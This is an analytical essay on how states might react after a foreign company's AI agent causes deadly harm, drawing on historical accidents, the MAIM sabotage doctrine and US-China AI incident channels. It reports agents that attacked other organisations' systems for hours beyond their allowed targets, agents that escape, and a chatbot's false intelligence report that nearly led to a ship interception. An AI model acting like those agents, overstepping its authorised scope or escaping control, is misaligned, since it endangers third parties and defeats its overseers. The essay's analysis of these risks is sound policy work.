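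Experiments are better at isolating causes. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to hypothetical attacks, varying the means of attack separately from the damage. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects. Schneider has also reported that players in US Naval War College war games between 2011 and 2016 were reluctant to answer cyberattacks with force.

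The deaths in the grid case could remove this restraint. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of invented cyber and conventional attacks on critical infrastructure. They concluded that only lethal cyberattacks produced strong support for military retaliation. Anger explained this effect better than fear or a sense of threat did.

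All these studies concern deliberate attacks. Few experiments, if any, seem to have tested how people react when a foreign company's AI agent kills someone by accident, so nobody can say how many would believe it was an accident or how much less they would want revenge if they did.

These designs also can't show what a leader would do. Someone filling in a questionnaire risks nothing and accepts the facts in the scenario, while a president has conflicting intelligence, advisers and an army that might lose. Surveys of ordinary people still have some use. Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public, and concluded in 2022 that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two. But few of those elites were heads of government, and none was in a real crisis. Leaders also help create the public anger that they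 later say forces them to act.

### The pretext of July 1914

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. The killing was deliberate, but it was unclear whether Serbia's government had any part in it. On 13 July Friedrich von Wiesner, the Austrian official who examined the evidence, reported that he had found nothing to suggest the Serbian government knew of the plot, but that individual Serbian officials had helped the killers get weapons and cross the border.

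By then most of Vienna's leaders had decided on war. The chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had urged war with Serbia more than 20 times in 1913. On 7 July, after Germany had promised its support, all the ministers but one favoured demands so severe that Serbia would have to refuse them. Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum on 23 July and gave Serbia 48 hours to answer. One of the ten demands was that Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a criminal inquiry in Serbia.

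Serbia accepted most of the demands, some with reservations, but refused that one as contrary to its constitution. On 28 July even the German emperor, Wilhelm II, wrote that the reply removed every reason for war. Austria-Hungary declared war that day, and within about a week five great powers were fighting.

Historians disagree about how far the murder was a pretext. The head of Serbian military intelligence, Dragutin Dimitrijević, had helped to organise the plot. Christopher Clark argues in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) that Austria-Hungary had a real grievance and good reason to doubt that Serbia would investigate its own officers. But Vienna could also have used a real grievance as a pretext, and the best evidence that it did is that its ministers wrote their terms hoping Serbia would refuse them.

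After the blackout, B could also make demands that it expects A to refuse. A could accept a demand for the test logs, but not a demand to let B's security service search every data centre in A within 48 hours. Other governments could test B's motives by asking which answer from A would satisfy it. If B can't name one, it probably wants the conflict.

### Iran Air 655 and the Belgrade embassy

When the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 on 3 July 1988, American officials at first said the ship had hit an Iranian fighter. President Reagan acknowledged the mistake later that day and expressed regret, but called the shooting a proper defensive action. The Pentagon also said the airliner had been descending towards the ship, outside its normal air corridor. In August the navy's investigation showed that the plane had been climbing, inside the corridor.

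Reagan offered payments to the families about a week after the attack. Iran instead sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996, when the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians on board, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. Iran's leaders had never accepted that the shooting was a mistake, and their suspicion grew when the navy gave the ship's captain a medal for his period in command.

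Iran did not go to war over the airliner, and its weakness and fear explain this better than anything the United States said. It was exhausted after almost eight years of fighting Iraq, and it accepted a United Nations ceasefire two weeks after the shooting. Some of its leaders seem to have taken the shooting as a sign that the United States was about to join the war on Iraq's side.

China was in a stronger position in 1999. On the night of 7 May, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 others. NATO called it a mistake within a day, and President Clinton apologised publicly on 10 May. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and the Chinese government suspended military contacts and talks on human rights and arms control.

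In June an American delegation explained in Beijing that intelligence officers had been looking for a Yugoslav arms agency and had used an unsound method to locate it from its street address. Their maps did not show the embassy's new site, and the databases of buildings to avoid listed its old one. China rejected this explanation as unconvincing, but the United States agreed in July to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and in December to pay $28 million for the building. China agreed to pay about $2.9 million for the damage to American diplomatic property. The two countries also signed a trade agreement in November that helped China join the World Trade Organization, which gave Beijing a strong reason to end the quarrel.

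The United States was much readier to believe an explanation when it was the victim. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Saddam Hussein quickly apologised and called it an accident. Reagan's government accepted that explanation, although Iraq never let American investigators question the pilot. At the time the United States favoured Iraq in its war with Iran.

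| | Iran Air 655 | Belgrade embassy | *Stark* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Same day, after a false first account | Within a day | Within about a day |
| Detailed explanation | After almost seven weeks | After about six weeks | Incomplete, without the pilot |
| Agreement on payment | After more than seven years | After 12 weeks for the victims and seven months for the building | After nearly two years |
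| Did the injured government believe it? | No | No | Broadly yes |

In these cases, whether the harmed state believed the explanation depended more on its existing relationship with the other state than on the quality of the evidence. Iran and China each rejected the explanation but didn't go to war over the incident, because they had more to lose than to gain from fighting. Three cases can't establish a general rule, particularly as all of them ended without war. But they suggest that A shouldn't expect a quick apology to convince a hostile B. An apology is useful because it gives a B that already wants to avoid war something to show its voters.

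### What AI changes

In 1988 the United States could admit its mistake the same day because the crew knew they had fired. After an AI accident, the home state may not know for weeks that it has anything to admit. OpenAI took almost three months to discover the Medicare breach and report it to Australia. A government that learns the cause of a disaster so late may suspect a cover-up, even if the company had just failed to read its logs.

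The injured state may also be unsure whose agent it was, as Hugging Face was for five days in July. Even a complete log may not show a human decision behind the harm. American investigators could ask the *Vincennes*' officers what each had seen on the screens. In the grid case, the engineers can explain why they started the test, but not why the model chose B's grid. According to Alpert in the Lowy Institute article, Anthropic caught its agents attacking other organisations' systems, and the attacks had continued for hours after its logs showed that the target was off limits. An injured state could easily mistake such neglect for permission.

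A state that wanted to attack could run the operation through a company and call it a failed test. The harmed state, B, must therefore ask whether the developer's home state, A, would behave differently if it were lying. Suppose B's leaders initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%. If A would apologise after 90% of accidents and 80% of attacks, an apology lowers their estimate only to 18%.

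Complete logs that B can check are much harder to fake. Suppose A would produce them within a day after 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. B's estimate of the chance of an attack would then fall below 3% if the logs arrived in that time and rise to 69% if they didn't. But if developers were so slow that A could produce logs within a day after only 20% of accidents, missing logs would raise the estimate only to 22%. B's leaders would have to decide with little more information than they started with, and after 2,000 deaths some of them might think a one-in-five chance was enough to act on. Fast disclosure therefore works best as a general practice, because missing logs are strong evidence of an attack only if logs usually arrive quickly after accidents.

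### A false intelligence report about a Chinese ship

An injured state's own AI could also cause the mistaken belief. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes such an error. That spring, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to intercept the ship, but shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

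An analyst used AI twice, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. A chatbot first combined public information with secret intercepts and drew the wrong conclusion about the ship's cargo list. The analyst then had AI format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which officers were used to trusting. The formatting may have done as much harm as the wrong conclusion, because it hid how weak the source was.

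The evidence for the story is fairly good, but it all comes from CNN's unnamed sources, whose accounts other outlets repeat. Four of those sources described the plan to intercept the ship, but only two said that an armed party was preparing to board while aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. CNN could not find out what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. A Pentagon official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* neither confirmed nor denied the account, and said that the military did not comment on specific intelligence reports. Alpert's article wrongly places the episode in September, when CNN published the story.

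The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. China did not go to war when American bombs killed three of its citizens in 1999, so it might not have gone to war over the search of one ship. But a boarding party could have met resistance, and the United States was already fighting nearby. There is reason for caution either way. If B's analysts used similar tools after the blackout, they could turn a weak suspicion about A's army into an official-looking finding before anyone had read the logs.

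### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists expect states to attack each other's AI projects before any accident has happened. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers do not attack because each could destroy the other in return. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

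1. A state that was the first to build AI far more capable than people could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals would regard either outcome as intolerable.
3. They can sabotage the project, because data centres are large, hard to hide and easy to damage.
4. Each state therefore expects others to wreck a bid for dominance, so it has reason not to make one.

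The sabotage would start with covert interference in a model's training. If that failed, a rival could move to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that something like this already exists. To make it more stable, they want states to explain in advance what they would do at each stage, to build data centres away from cities and to consider mutual inspections.

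Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would reliably deter states. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND research organisation argued in 2025 that rivals might not know when a project was becoming dangerous, or whether sabotage would stop it. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, calls this an observability problem. A rival could miss a breakthrough that needed little new hardware, or attack an ordinary data centre by mistake. Nuclear deterrence is simpler because each side knows what a nuclear attack looks like and can be fairly sure that it could respond. Supporters of MAIM reply that states have long deterred each other without exact red lines, and that the alternatives may be worse.

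Earlier sabotage gives some support to both sides. The Stuxnet malware is thought to have ruined about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without causing a war, but it only delayed Iran's nuclear programme. A state that sabotaged a rival's AI project could not be confident of doing more than delaying it.

The most dangerous feature of MAIM when accidents happen is that sabotage and malfunction can look the same. If A's most advanced model fails during training, A may suspect B and retaliate for something B never did. If the model instead blacks out B's grid, B may conclude that A has lost control and attack the project to prevent something worse. Hendrycks and his co-authors' reasoning implies that B could do this even while accepting that the blackout was an accident. Early sabotage would usually fail the legal tests for both countermeasures and necessity.

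Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November doubting that people could stay in control of AI vastly more capable than themselves, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If leaders in other countries share that fear, they have a motive to sabotage even a rival they don't consider hostile.

### Tariffs against countries that regulate

Home states can retaliate too. If a foreign government fines a developer or makes it buy insurance, the developer's home state may treat the measure as an attack on its industry and respond with tariffs. In February 2025, President Trump issued a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies.

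On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, most of which are American. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax. In July Trump raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50%. He mainly cited the prosecution of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, but also Brazilian court rulings against American social media companies. The European Union has resisted more. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in advertising technology, and kept the fine when Trump threatened a trade investigation.

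American complaints about such rules are partly justified, because a tax that applies only above a high revenue threshold can fall almost entirely on American companies. The same complaint isn't justified against a safety rule that B applies equally to its own developers. A's tariffs are retorsion as long as they stay within the limits A has promised in trade agreements. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers statute behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. Other American trade laws still allow tariffs, but usually require an investigation first, so imposing them takes longer.

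With A's government backing the company, B might have to choose between protecting its grid and protecting its exports. If B gave way, it would lose the lawful measures that could reassure its voters, and those who wanted a harsher response would have a stronger case. A's government would also find it harder to deny any part in the company's conduct.

### Warning, joint investigation and early payment

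The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar danger, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The side whose weapon was involved had to make every effort to render it harmless. A similar agreement on AI could oblige A to warn B as soon as A learned that an agent had escaped, and to switch the agent off. B would then have less to fear and would spend less time guessing what had happened.

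But a government can warn others only about incidents it knows about. Governments own their nuclear weapons, but private companies run most advanced AI agents, so A would first have to make its companies report escapes within hours. Someone in the country being warned would also have to read the message, and OpenAI's warning to Australia went to an inbox for tips from the public.

A joint investigation would help reassure a suspicious B, but the state that caused the accident may refuse one. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, killing no one. India acknowledged the launch two days later, after Pakistan had made it public, and blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan complained that India had not warned it at once and asked for a joint inquiry. India refused, held its own inquiry and dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan did not retaliate,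 though it might have shown less restraint if the missile had killed people.

An AI developer would have its own reasons to refuse to share its logs, which may contain trade secrets and clues to how others could attack its systems. As a compromise, experts from both states and a neutral country could examine the relevant logs at the company's offices without taking copies. They would need access to the original records, because B will not trust the company's selection. The states should agree on the method before the first accident, when neither knows whether it will be the victim.

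Early payment is easier to arrange. A could send $50,000 to each of the 2,000 bereaved families within weeks, while stating that it admits no liability and will deduct the money from any later award. That would cost $100 million, or 0.25% of the losses in the grid case. Reagan's early offer in 1988 did not satisfy Iran, so A shouldn't expect money to change a hostile government's mind. It might still reduce the families' anger, if they could accept it without giving up their claims.

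### The US-China channel

The United States and China have started to build a warning system for AI incidents. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert to Chinese officials in New York, keeping the dispute over chip exports out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that week, at their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to begin a regular dialogue. ABC News reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Defence officials from both countries met to work on this on 2 and 3 November, but the American side gave no details of what they had agreed (UA.News, *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*).

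The agreement came sooner than some experts had expected. In July, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had worked on US-China cyber talks for more than a decade, predicted that only a very serious incident would bring the two governments to agree on anything (interview in Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). Graham Webster of Stanford University was more hopeful in the same interview, because both countries fear criminals and terrorists who use AI. But Nguyen's underlying point was that the two sides hardly trust each other, which is as much a problem for using a channel as for creating one.

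The channel may not yet work. In a November speech, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). EconoTimes reported on 17 November that no public statement explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The governments also haven't published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count. Without a definition, each side can stay silent about an event and later claim that it didn't qualify.

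Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The next day Bessent said that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA reports that this promise appears in none of the written statements from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The promise would not have prevented the blackout in variant 1, which began as a company's test, not a military operation. It also would not have prevented the operation based on the false report about the Chinese ship, because people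 ordered that operation after reading the report.

A working hotline may also fail when a government is angry. The American and Chinese presidents already had one in 1999, but Jiang Zemin did not speak to Clinton until a week after the Belgrade bombing. China suspended military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. These failures are a reason to let technical staff use the AI channel routinely for small incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise calls for a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who have exchanged many minor warnings will find it easier to send a serious one, and their superiors may be less inclined to cut the line in protest.

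The message must contain something that an attacker couldn't easily fake. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks an AI hotline could help but sees no clear way for either government to assure the other that an attack is not under way. A could make its assurance more credible by switching off the agent while B watched its own network, and by letting B's experts speak directly to the company's engineers. China and the United States could practise this beforehand with a harmless agent. Australia and other countries outside the arrangement would still depend on what the company or its home state chose to tell them.
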